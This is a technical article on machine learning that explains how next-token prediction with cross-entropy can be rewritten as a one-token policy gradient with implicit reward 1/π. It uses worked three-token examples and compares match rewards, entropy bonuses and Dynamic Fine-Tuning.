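# Imitation learning as short-horizon reinforcement learning: next-token prediction and token-level rewards

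## Next-token prediction and reinforcement learning: the basic terms

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Tokens are words or pieces of words, and a model's vocabulary is the set of tokens available to it. Developers train these models in two ways that textbooks usually treat separately. In next-token prediction, training adjusts the network's parameters to make each token in existing text more probable given the text before it. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces text, a person or a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring output more probable.

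Next-token prediction is a kind of imitation, while reinforcement learning is closer to trial and error. But one can describe a next-token predictor as a reinforcement learner whose task ends after a single token and whose reward depends on matching the text. Some parts of that description are exact identities, while others hold only for the gradient, the direction in which training moves the parameters. Telling them apart requires terms from both fields, a few of which (notably "horizon" and "on-policy") have more than one meaning in the literature.

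### The model as a policy

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes an agent that acts in an environment, which responds to each action. The agent chooses its actions according to a rule called the policy, and the goal is to find a policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. The usual formal model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities. In an MDP, the next state depends only on the current state and action.

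Text generation fits this model closely. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_t$ for the $t$-th token of the response and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before it. The state is the prefix, $s_t = (x, y_{<t})$. The action is the next token, $a_t = y_t$. The policy $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the model itself, with parameters $\theta$. The transition just appends the token to the prefix, and the process stops at a special end-of-sequence token. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, point out that this transition is deterministic: once the prefix and the token are fixed, so is the next prefix. All the randomness is in the policy, and the probability of a whole response is a product of token probabilities:

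$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

(This holds while the model writes alone. If a user or a software tool contributes text partway through, the environment does more than append.)

What counts as one action is partly a convention. *CPGD* (2025), a paper on stabilising reinforcement learning for language models, distinguishes the token-level MDP above from a response-level MDP, in which the prompt is the only state, the whole response is a single action and the episode ends after one step. A "one-step episode" could therefore mean a single token or a response of ten thousand tokens. Describing next-token prediction as reinforcement learning requires the token-level version.

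### Cross-entropy and imitation

The standard loss for next-token prediction is cross-entropy. For a token that occurred in the data, it is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token:

$$\ell_t = -\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities, so the sum of these losses is the negative log-probability of the whole text. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) notes that minimising this sum is therefore the same as maximum likelihood estimation over complete sequences, even though each loss is for a single token.

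A toy case makes this concrete. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and C, and some prefix appears many times in the training data. A follows it 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. The model currently gives these tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With natural logarithms, the losses are:

| Next token | Frequency in the data | Model's probability | Loss when this token occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
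| A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.204 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.609 |

The average loss, weighted by the data frequencies, is 0.938. The lowest possible average is 0.898, the entropy of the data at this prefix, which a model would reach by reproducing the frequencies exactly. C has the highest loss even though the model gives it twice its frequency in the data, because a single loss measures only how improbable the observed token was under the model. Detecting that C's probability is too high requires averaging the loss over many continuations.

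During this training, the prefix always comes from the data, even where the model would have written something else. This is called teacher forcing. If the text is A, B, A and the model would probably have put C second, the loss on the third token still uses the prefix A, B. Teacher forcing has a large practical advantage because the fixed text lets the network score every position in one parallel pass, whereas generating text requires sampling one token after another.

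Researchers in robotics and control have long used the same method under the name behaviour cloning. They record an expert, such as a human driver, then use supervised learning to train a policy to predict the expert's action in the states the expert visited. Next-token prediction is a special case in which the states are prefixes and the expert is the source of the text. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), a theoretical study of imitation learning, writes out both objectives, which are the same sum of log-probabilities. This part of the correspondence is exact and involves no reward. In pretraining, the long first phase of training on a large general corpus, the "expert" is whoever wrote the corpus, competent or not.

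Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) starts from a pretrained model and applies behaviour cloning to chosen example responses, which can come from people or from a stronger "teacher" model. It uses the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining but differs in its starting point and selection of text.

### Reward, return and horizon

A reward $r_t$ is a number attached to taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. An episode is the stretch of actions over which rewards add up before the process starts again, and the total is the return. For judging a particular action, the useful quantity is the return from that action onward:

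$$G_t = \sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t} r_k.$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. Shen and colleagues set it to 1 for language models because a response always ends and a token's position is no reason to discount its reward.

Many rewards for language models are outcome rewards, which score the response as a whole. In *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026), every token receives zero except the end-of-sequence token, which receives the score of the whole response. A five-token response with a correct answer might receive 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, and with $\gamma = 1$ the return from each of the five positions is 1. A token-level reward instead scores each token separately. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier tokens deserve credit for a later reward, and it gets harder as responses get longer.

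The horizon of a training method is the number of steps of future reward for which an action gets credit. When $\gamma = 0$, the return $G_t$ equals $r_t$, so the horizon is one token. When $\gamma = 1$, the horizon extends to the end of the episode.

Imitation-learning theorists usually use "horizon" to mean the length of the sequence. Rohatgi and colleagues use $H$ this way, and *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (2025) likewise uses $H$ for the token budget. Pretraining on thousand-token passages has a horizon of 1,000 in this sense, but a horizon of 1 in the credit-assignment sense, because no token's score includes anything that happens after it. Sequence length matters for how errors accumulate when the model writes on its own, while the credit-assignment horizon determines which consequences of a token can affect its training signal.

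The value $V(s)$ is the average return from state $s$ under the current policy, and $Q(s,a)$ is the average return after taking action $a$ in that state and then following the policy. The advantage, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, is positive when an action does better than the policy's average from that state. A baseline $b(s)$ is any reference level subtracted from the return before the return is used as a weight, and $V(s)$ is a common choice.

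### The policy gradient

Take a single prefix and a single token. The expected reward is $J(\theta) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\, r(a)$, and training should move $\theta$ in the direction that raises it. Differentiating gives $\sum_a r(a) \nabla \pi_\theta(a)$, a sum over every possible action. For three tokens that's easy. For whole responses, nobody could enumerate the terms, and the sum is not yet an average that samples could approximate. The log-derivative identity, $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, turns it into one:

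$$\nabla J = \sum_a r(a)\, \nabla \pi_\theta(a) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\, r(a)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[ r(a)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a) \big].$$

Estimating this gradient means drawing a token from the model, finding the parameter change that would make that token more probable, multiplying that change by the reward, and averaging over many draws. The factor $\pi_\theta(a)$ needs no separate calculation because the model draws each token $a$ with that probability.

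For a sequence of actions, the same argument gives

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[ \sum_t G_t\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \Big].$$

Shen and colleagues derive this step by step. The logarithm turns the product of token probabilities into a sum. The transition terms drop out because appending a token doesn't depend on $\theta$. Rewards from before step $t$ also drop out because the action at $t$ can't affect them and their contribution averages to zero.

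The expression above is the full gradient of expected reward only if the reward $r$ does not depend on $\theta$. If it does, the product rule adds a second term. The samples also have to come from the current policy. If they come from another distribution, one can correct for this by multiplying each sample's term by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under that distribution, which is called importance sampling.

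Subtracting a baseline changes the variance of the gradient estimate but not its expected value, because $\mathbb{E}[b \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a)] = b \nabla \sum_a \pi_\theta(a) = b \nabla 1 = 0$. According to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), the only requirement is that the baseline not depend on the action.

Language models compute a raw score, or logit, for each token and convert the scores to probabilities with the softmax function. In the toy model, if a grader ignores the training text and gives a reward of 1 for C and 0 for A or B, the expected reward is the model's probability of C, 0.2. Its derivative with respect to C's logit is $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$. Sampling gives the same value on average, because one draw in five is C and contributes 0.8, while the other draws contribute nothing. If a baseline of 0.2 is subtracted from the reward, a draw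 of C contributes 0.64 and any other draw contributes 0.04. The average is still 0.16, but the variance of a single-draw estimate falls from 0.102 to 0.058.

### Forward and reverse KL divergence

Imitation methods also need a measure of how far the model is from its target. Let $q$ be the target distribution over the next token, from the data or a teacher, and $\pi$ the model's. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence comes in two directions:

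$$\text{forward: } \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_a q(a) \log \frac{q(a)}{\pi(a)}, \qquad \text{reverse: } \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, q) = \sum_a \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi(a)}{q(a)}.$$

The forward and reverse KL divergences are both zero when the distributions agree and positive otherwise. The forward divergence averages over tokens drawn from the target distribution, and the reverse averages over tokens drawn from the model's own. In the toy example, they are 0.040 and 0.047, respectively.

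Forward KL also equals the average loss of 0.938 minus the entropy of 0.898. Entropy doesn't depend on the model, so training on cross-entropy minimises forward KL. The two directions give very different values when the model assigns a token zero probability. If the model gave A a probability of 0.65, B 0.35 and C 0, forward KL would be infinite because C occurs in the data, but reverse KL would be only about 0.106.

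Training with forward KL requires only samples from the target, which a text corpus provides. Training with reverse KL requires the target's probability for each token the model produces. A corpus seldom provides this, because most long prefixes occur in it once or never, but a teacher model can provide it at any prefix. *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, uses a larger model's token-by-token scores in this way to train a small model.

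### Three choices in any training method

In these terms, a training method consists of three decisions, and a developer can change any one without changing the other two.

One difference is that teacher forcing takes prefixes from data, whereas reinforcement learning usually takes them from the model's own output. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) organizes its whole survey of the field around this distinction, because the source of the prefixes determines which states a model trains on and so which of its mistakes training can correct. A single response can also combine both sources, as in *Blending Supervised and Reinforcement Fine-Tuning with Prefix Sampling* (2025), which allows sequences that come partly from an expert and partly from the model.

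The term "on-policy" is ambiguous here. Zhao and colleagues use it for training on whole responses sampled from the current model. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity or Precision?*, use it both in this sense and in a narrower one, for an expectation over the next token sampled from the model at a prefix that still comes from the corpus. A method can therefore be on-policy in its tokens and off-policy in its prefixes.

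Another decision is whether the reward measures agreement with a text or a teacher, or success at a task, such as giving a correct answer or writing a program that passes its tests.

The last is the horizon, or how far ahead credit reaches. Earlier classifications tend to leave this out. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) broke training methods down into a data source, a reward function and an algorithm that turns rewards into a weight on each gradient, but did not list the horizon separately, though it deserves its own entry. Thinking Machines sampled text from the small model, scored every token against the teacher and set the discount factor to zero, so that each token was credited only with its own score. They considered a positive discount factor more correct mathematically but found that it did not improve results in practice. Changing the discount factor would have changed the horizon without changing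 the prefixes or the reward.

| Method | Prefixes | Reward | Reach of credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | General corpus | Match with the text | One token |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Chosen example responses | Match with the text | One token |
| Distillation as Thinking Machines ran it | Model's own output | Agreement with a teacher | One token |
| RL with an outcome reward | Model's own output | Success at a task | End of the response |

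Neither of the two supervised methods uses an explicit reward. Their entries in the "reward" column are based on rewriting the cross-entropy gradient as a one-token policy gradient, which is done later. The usual experiment, which compares SFT with reinforcement learning on an outcome reward, is hard to interpret because the two methods differ in all three columns of the table, and any of these differences could explain a difference between the resulting models.

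## How the cross-entropy gradient becomes a one-token policy gradient

Cross-entropy training has no explicit reward. To describe it as reinforcement learning, we need a reward that makes the policy gradient equal to the cross-entropy gradient. Such a reward exists for every prefix and observed token, but it is unusual because it depends on the policy it trains and its expected value is always 1.

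### The derivation

Ming, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *One-Token Rollout*, treat the generation of a single token as a complete trajectory of length one. Each sum over time steps in the policy gradient then has only one term. At a fixed prefix, with $\pi(a)$ as shorthand for $\pi_\theta(a \mid s_t)$, what remains is

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[ r(a)\, \nabla \log \pi(a) \big].$$

Wu and colleagues use the same one-token episode in *Diversity or Precision?*, on the condition that the reward depends only on the current prefix and token. Let $y_t$ be the token that occurred in the data. Their derivation then runs as follows:

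$$\begin{aligned}
\nabla \log \pi(y_t) &= \frac{1}{\pi(y_t)}\, \nabla \pi(y_t) \\
&= \sum_a \frac{\mathbf{1}[a = y_t]}{\pi(a)}\, \nabla \pi(a) \\
&= \sum_a \pi(a)\, \frac{\mathbf{1}[a = y_t]}{\pi(a)}\, \nabla \log \pi(a) \\
&= \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[ \frac{\mathbf{1}[a = y_t]}{\pi(a)}\, \nabla \log \pi(a) \right].
\end{aligned}$$

The derivation starts by differentiating the logarithm. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[a = y_t]$ equals 1 when $a$ is the observed token and 0 otherwise, so the sum over the vocabulary only adds zeros. The last two lines apply the log-derivative identity, just as in the policy gradient. Comparing the result with the one-token policy gradient gives the implicit reward:

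$$r_{\mathrm{CE}}(a) = \mathrm{sg}\left( \frac{\mathbf{1}[a = y_t]}{\pi(a)} \right).$$

The reward is $1/\pi(y_t)$ for the token $y_t$ and 0 for any other token. Here $\mathrm{sg}$ stands for "stop-gradient", which means treating a computed quantity as a constant during differentiation.

The identity holds only if we treat the reward as a constant when differentiating. Otherwise, the gradient would be zero, because the expected reward is $\pi(y_t) \times 1/\pi(y_t) = 1$ for all parameter values. By the product rule, differentiating the reward adds a term $\pi(y_t)\, \nabla (1/\pi(y_t)) = -\nabla \log \pi(y_t)$, which cancels the term we want. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, therefore describe the formula as an exact identity between gradients, not as the derivative of an expected reward. The only other requirements are a finite vocabulary and a positive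 probability for every token, which the softmax guarantees.

A few months before *Diversity or Precision?*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, published the same identity for whole responses. There the state is the prompt $x$, the action is a complete response $y$, and $y^\star$ is the reference response in the training set:

$$\nabla \log \pi(y^\star \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[ \frac{\mathbf{1}[y = y^\star]}{\pi(y \mid x)}\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) \right].$$

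They derive this by importance sampling, which corrects for drawing responses from the model instead of the data. For a given prompt, the training set puts all its probability on $y^\star$, so the correction is the indicator $\mathbf{1}[y = y^\star]$ divided by $\pi(y \mid x)$. They call the indicator the reward and $1/\pi$ the importance weight, whereas *Diversity or Precision?* treats the whole fraction as the reward, which gives the same gradient.

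If a model gives the two tokens of a reference response probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5, the whole response has probability 0.1. The whole-response description has one episode with a reward of 10, which the model would get on one draw in ten. The token-level description has two episodes with rewards of 5 and 2, which the model would get on one draw in five and one draw in two, respectively. Both descriptions have the same average gradient, the sum of the two tokens' log-probability gradients, so the gradient alone doesn't determine the length of the implicit episode. The one-token description is more informative because it separates the response into terms that each depend on one prefix and one observed token.

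### What sampling would cost

In the three-token example, the model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Suppose C occurs. The gradient of $\log \pi(\mathrm{C})$ with respect to the three logits is (−0.5, −0.3, +0.8). The entry for C is 1 minus its probability, and the entries for A and B are the negatives of their probabilities. Ordinary supervised training makes this same update, scaled by the learning rate.

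A reinforcement learner would draw a token from the model. One draw in five is C, which earns a reward of 1/0.2 = 5 and contributes 5 × (−0.5, −0.3, +0.8) = (−2.5, −1.5, +4.0). The other draws earn no reward, so they contribute nothing. The average contribution is a fifth of (−2.5, −1.5, +4.0), which is (−0.5, −0.3, +0.8) again.

The sampled gradient matches the cross-entropy gradient on average, but single draws are very noisy. The reward has mean 1 and variance $1/\pi(y_t) - 1$, which is 4 in this example. For an observed token with a probability of 0.001, the variance is 999, and a hundred draws would miss the token about 90% of the time. Supervised learning avoids this noise because only the observed token has a nonzero reward and the network outputs its probability, so training can compute the expectation exactly from a single term.

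Subtracting a baseline of 1 from the reward changes the variance of the gradient estimate but not its expected value. The reward for C becomes 4, and the rewards for A and B become −1. *Diversity or Precision?* contrasts reinforcement learning, which often penalises bad actions explicitly, with cross-entropy, which gives unobserved tokens a reward of exactly zero. But *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* notes that a baseline puts a signed coefficient on every token in the vocabulary without changing the gradient. Whether cross-entropy "penalises" A and B therefore depends on the choice of baseline.

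With or without the baseline, A and B lose probability to C, since the three probabilities must sum to 1. In a larger vocabulary, the unobserved tokens still lose probability as a group, but an individual token can gain. If A had a probability of 0.49 and a fourth token D had 0.01, a small step on the logits would slightly raise D's probability, because D's logit would fall by far less than A's or B's.

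Researchers disagree about the size of these updates. Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *GFT*, argue that $1/\pi$ grows without limit as the expert's token becomes less probable, and that supervised fine-tuning therefore suffers from "gradient explosion". *On the Generalization of SFT* likewise attributes excessively large gradients to this factor. Li and colleagues reply that the probability of sampling the token cancels the factor in expectation, and the arithmetic supports them. However improbable the observed token, the gradient of its cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits has no component larger than 1 in magnitude, and its norm is at most $\sqrt{2}$.

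The weight $1/\pi$ can be very misleading when it is computed for a whole response. For a 200-token response in which every token has a probability of 0.5, $1/\pi$ is $2^{200}$, or about $10^{60}$, but the gradient is a sum of 200 terms, each of ordinary size at its own logits. The gradient with respect to the parameters also depends on how strongly they move the logits, so it can be large, but not because of $1/\pi$. Gan and colleagues report volatile training after removing their limit on the weight. Their method also lowers the probability of responses that score below average, so the volatility doesn't show that plain cross-entropy explodes.

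Cross-entropy still makes its largest corrections on the observed tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability. The observed token's logit rises in proportion to $1 - \pi(y_t)$, which is 0.8 for C and would be 0.1 for a token with a probability of 0.9.

### A plain reward for matching

The obvious reward for imitation is 1 for producing the observed token and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is $\pi(y_t)$, whose gradient is $\nabla \pi(y_t) = \pi(y_t)\, \nabla \log \pi(y_t)$. This points in the same direction as the cross-entropy gradient for that observation but is scaled by $\pi(y_t)$. If C were observed, the update would be (−0.10, −0.06, +0.16). For an observed token with a probability of 0.001, cross-entropy would raise the logit by 0.999, while the match reward would raise it by about 0.001.

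For a single observation, this looks like a difference in step size. Over a corpus it changes what the model learns, because the rescaling differs from one observed token to another. Let $q(a)$ be the frequency with which token $a$ follows the prefix in the data, here 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The two objectives are

$$J_{\text{match}} = \sum_a q(a)\, \pi(a), \qquad J_{\mathrm{CE}} = \sum_a q(a) \log \pi(a).$$

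The match objective is the model's chance of guessing the next token, which here is an average of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 weighted by the model's probabilities. It is highest when all the weight is on 0.6, so the best policy is (1, 0, 0), which always produces A and matches the data 60% of the time. A policy that reproduced the data's frequencies would match only 46% of the time (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01). Cross-entropy is lowest at those frequencies, (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and would give the policy (1, 0, 0) an infinite loss the first time B occurred. Training on cross-entropy therefore makes the model imitate the source of the text, even though always producing A would match the next token more often.

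The $1/\pi$ factor produces this difference. Averaged over the data, the implicit reward of token $a$ is $q(a)/\pi(a)$, its frequency in the data divided by the probability the model gives it. This is 1.2 for A, 1.0 for B and 0.5 for C. As the model raises A's probability, A's reward falls. When the model's probabilities match the data frequencies, every token has the same reward, 1, so the expected update is zero. *A Parametric Class of Approximate Gradient Updates for Policy Optimization* (2022) contains the same expression for a general target distribution, with a baseline of 1 subtracted, so the maximum-likelihood update weights each action by the target probability divided by the policy's probability, minus 1. Under the match reward, A keeps its advantage over the other tokens however often the model produces it, so the expected update keeps pushing A's probability toward 1.

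*An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) derives the match objective for image classification, with accuracy as the reward, and then replaces each probability with its logarithm on the grounds that a monotonic function doesn't move the optimum. This is correct if each input has one fixed label and the model can fit all of them, since every label's probability can then go to 1 under either objective. It fails when an input has several labels, because a weighted sum of logarithms is not a monotonic function of the weighted sum of the probabilities. Several labels per input is the usual case in text, where most prefixes have more than one plausible continuation.

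*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) connects the two objectives with a series. If $p$ is the probability of a match, then

$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-p)^k}{k},$$

where $(1-p)^k$ is the chance that $k$ independent draws all miss. The leading term alone is $p - 1$, which has the same gradient as the expected match reward. In this sense, expected reward is a first-order approximation to log-likelihood. Including more terms raises the weight on $\nabla p$ from 1 towards $1/p$. For $p = 0.2$, five terms give a weight of 3.36, ten give 4.46 and the full series gives 5.

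The paper's basic estimator draws $N$ samples, adds up $\nabla \log \pi$ for the successful ones and divides by the number of successes, whereas a standard policy gradient divides by $N$. If no sample succeeds, the estimate is zero. Its expected value is the gradient of the series cut off after $N$ terms. In the one-token case, any batch that contains at least one C gives exactly the cross-entropy gradient, (−0.5, −0.3, +0.8). A batch of five contains at least one C with probability 0.67, so the expected update is 0.67 times the cross-entropy gradient, or 3.36 times the match gradient. The estimator is meant for problems where a model reasons at length before answering and the probability of a correct answer can't be computed directly. A next-token predictor outputs the probability of the observed token, so the gradient of the full series can be computed without sampling.

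*One-Token Rollout* samples 256 candidate tokens from the model at every position of a training response, gives a reward of 1 to those that match the data and −0.1 to the rest, and applies the policy gradient. Ming and colleagues used this method to fine-tune five models on 5,000 worked mathematics problems. For all five, the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks was higher than with supervised fine-tuning, by about 1 to 9 points. They attribute the gains to training on the model's own samples.

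The change in objective may explain the improvement. If the candidates came from the model's own distribution, the constant −0.1 would act as a baseline, and the expected update would be $1.1\, \nabla \pi(y_t)$, which is the gradient of a match reward and can be computed without sampling. (The method samples from a somewhat flattened distribution, which adds a correction that can also be computed exactly.) The experiment therefore compares two objectives and can't show that the improvement comes from sampling tokens.

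*Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) found that in fine-tuning, objectives like the match reward did better than cross-entropy where the model was already strong and worse where it was weak. Several other methods deliberately change the weight on each token.

### Two readings with a fixed objective

The implicit reward $1/\pi$ changes at every update. There are two ways to describe next-token prediction as maximising a fixed objective, but each has a drawback.

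We can treat the model's whole probability distribution over the next token, given a prefix, as the action. The reward is then the logarithm of the probability that this distribution gave to the token that appears in the data. Statisticians call this reward the log score, and its expected value is highest when the distribution matches the true frequencies. The expected reward is exactly minus the cross-entropy, so the reinforcement learning and next-token prediction objectives agree, as well as their gradients.

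*RLP* (2025) uses a reward of this kind in reinforcement learning. The model samples a "thought" before it predicts the next token. The reward is the log-probability of the observed token given the thought, minus its log-probability under a baseline without the thought. The average reward is therefore how much the thought lowers the cross-entropy.

The price of the log-score reading is that it makes no use of the policy-gradient formula. The reward depends directly on the parameters, and training differentiates straight through it. *You Can Learn Tokenization End-to-End with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how the two kinds of gradient separate when a model first samples a decision $a$ (in that paper, where to put the boundaries between tokens) and then scores the text $y$:

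$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[\log p(y \mid a, x)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[ \nabla \log p(y \mid a, x) + \log p(y \mid a, x)\, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid x) \big].$$

The left-hand term inside the brackets is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient, and the right-hand term is a policy gradient for the sampled decision. In plain next-token prediction, the model samples no decision before scoring the text, so only the cross-entropy term remains. Calling the log score a "reward" here only means that it is the negative of the loss.

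The other reading keeps the token as the action and adds an entropy bonus, an extra reward for spreading probability over several tokens. Let the reward for token $a$ be $\log q(a)$, the logarithm of its frequency in the data. This is a fixed number for each token: −0.51 for A, −1.20 for B and −2.30 for C. Maximising it alone would again lead to A every time. With the entropy $H(\pi)$ added, the objective becomes

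$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[\log q(a)\big] + H(\pi) = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, q),$$

which is minus the reverse KL divergence. At the current policy, the expected reward is −1.077 and the entropy is 1.030, which add up to −0.047. The maximum is zero, at $\pi = q$.

This is a standard form of reinforcement learning, with real sampled actions and a reward that doesn't depend on the policy. It has the same optimum as cross-entropy but a different gradient. Li and colleagues prove that the gradient of the entropy is itself a policy gradient, in which each token's weight, up to a baseline, is $-\log \pi(a)$. Adding the fixed reward gives each token a total weight of $\log\big(q(a)/\pi(a)\big)$, where cross-entropy has $q(a)/\pi(a) - 1$. For ratios near 1, these are almost equal, so the two methods behave alike when the model is close to the data. They differ when it is far away. The table compares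 the objectives at the current policy, averaged over the data and without baselines:

| Objective | Weights on A, B, C | Logit updates for A, B, C | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match reward | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | +0.095, −0.033, −0.062 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Cross-entropy | 1.2, 1.0, 0.5 | +0.100, 0, −0.100 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 |
| Log-frequency reward with entropy bonus | 0.18, 0, −0.69 | +0.115, +0.014, −0.129 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 |

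The model already gives B its correct probability, and cross-entropy leaves B's logit alone. The match reward pushes it down anyway.

The entropy-bonus reading, like any use of reverse KL, requires $q(a)$ at every prefix, which a corpus seldom supplies. The shared optimum of forward and reverse KL also assumes that the model can reproduce $q$ at every prefix. If the model has to fit some prefixes less well in order to fit others better, the two objectives will lead to different trade-offs.

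### How far the equivalence goes

For a fixed prefix and observed token, the cross-entropy gradient and the one-token policy gradient with reward $1/\pi$ are equal at every value of the parameters. Replacing the cross-entropy gradient with the exact expectation of the policy gradient at each update would therefore produce the same sequence of models. The proof doesn't assume anything about the quality of the data.

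No fixed token-level reward can replace the cross-entropy objective without an entropy bonus or something like it. The expected reward is a weighted average of the token rewards, so always choosing a highest-reward token maximises it. A mixed policy such as (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) could be optimal only if all three rewards were equal, and then every other policy would be just as good. The implicit reward in cross-entropy training can lead to a mixed policy only because training recalculates the reward at each step. If we froze the example's averaged rewards at 1.2, 1.0 and 0.5 and kept training, the model would end up always choosing A.

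The implicit reward also cannot measure progress. Its expected value is 1 for both an untrained model and a perfect one, so a graph of average reward during training would be flat. Li and colleagues call the policy form "a gradient surrogate, not necessarily an equality of scalar objectives", meaning that its gradient gives the right update even though its value is not the quantity that training improves.

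The rewriting is also available for many losses besides cross-entropy. For any differentiable function $f$ of the token probabilities at a prefix, the chain rule and the log-derivative identity give

$$\nabla f(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[ \frac{\partial f}{\partial \pi(a)}\, \nabla \log \pi(a) \right],$$

with the derivative $\partial f / \partial \pi(a)$ held constant as the "reward". Setting $f = \log \pi(y_t)$ gives the implicit reward of cross-entropy, and $f = \pi(y_t)$ gives the match reward. A squared-error loss on the probabilities would have an implicit reward too. So the existence of a policy-gradient form says little about whether a training method resembles reinforcement learning in other respects. The particular weight that comes out, here $1/\pi$, is the informative part.

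The expectation is over tokens sampled from the model, but teacher forcing still takes the prefixes from the data. Li and colleagues state that an on-policy expectation over actions does not imply on-policy trajectories. If the model samples a token that differs from the text, the reward is zero and the next prefix still contains the text's token, so the model is never trained on what it would generate after its own token. In the whole-response identity, the model notionally generates the prefixes too, but every response other than the reference has zero weight, so again only the prefixes in the data contribute.

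Saying that a model tries out tokens and earns rewards for matching is therefore only a figure of speech, because training involves no trials and doesn't evaluate alternative tokens on their merits. C might be an excellent continuation, but its implicit reward would still be zero whenever the text has A. *On the Generalization of SFT* says that the reinforcement-learning description "serves solely as a theoretical lens".

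That paper and *GFT* nevertheless use the description to explain why supervised fine-tuning often generalises worse than reinforcement learning. They attribute the gap to a sparse implicit reward and an unstable $1/\pi$ weight. The identity alone doesn't establish this explanation, because a baseline can make the reward nonzero on every token without changing the expected update, and the $1/\pi$ weight cancels out of the gradient with respect to the logits. The identity does isolate the weight on each observed token, which developers can change, but experiments are needed to show whether changing it produces a better model.

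## Changing the implicit reward on each token

The most direct way to change the implicit reward is to cancel the $1/\pi$ factor. In *On the Generalization of SFT*, Wu and colleagues do this with Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), which multiplies each token's loss by the probability the model currently gives that token. This one-line code change gives fine-tuning a different objective.

### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

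For a reference response $y$, the DFT loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DFT}} = -\sum_t \mathrm{sg}\big(\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big) \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Training treats the weight as a constant, so the gradient of each term is $-\pi(y_t)\, \nabla \log \pi(y_t) = -\nabla \pi(y_t)$. Gradient descent on the loss is therefore gradient ascent on $\sum_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, the sum of the match probabilities at the prefixes in the data. This sum is the expected value of the plain match reward, which doesn't depend on the policy, so DFT maximises a real expected reward.

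The stop-gradient is essential. Without it, each term would be $-\pi \log \pi$, whose derivative with respect to $\pi$ is $-(1 + \log \pi)$. This derivative is positive whenever $\pi$ is below $1/e$ (about 0.37), so gradient descent would make those observed tokens even less probable.

Like any match reward, DFT favours always producing the most frequent continuation. But most long prefixes occur only once in a fine-tuning set, and for these both DFT and cross-entropy reach their optimum when the observed token has probability 1. In practice, the two differ in how strongly they train on each token. Cross-entropy raises the observed token's logit in proportion to $1 - \pi$, where $\pi$ is the model's probability for that token. DFT raises it in proportion to $\pi(1 - \pi)$, which peaks at $\pi = 0.5$ and falls to zero at $\pi = 0$ and $\pi = 1$.

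Wu and colleagues derive DFT from the whole-response identity, where the factor to cancel is $1/\pi(y^\star \mid x)$. Cancelling it gives the gradient of the probability of reproducing the entire response. They then switch to token-level weights for numerical stability, but this changes the objective from a product of token probabilities to a sum. If a response has two tokens with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5, whole-response weighting multiplies both losses by 0.1, so their relative weights stay the same. Token-level weighting multiplies the first loss by 0.2 and the second by 0.5, which gives the second more relative weight.

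In the paper's tests on one model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, nearly all of the improvement came from the change to token-level weights. The model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks was 15.92 before training, 15.75 with whole-response weights and 31.58 with token-level weights. A third variant weighted each response by the geometric mean of its token probabilities, which avoids extremely small numbers but still gives every token in a response the same weight. It scored 17.21, slightly below ordinary SFT at 18.01. So numerical stability can't be the whole reason that token-level weights work. The whole-response argument doesn't explain their success either, while the one-token description at least matches how the method runs.

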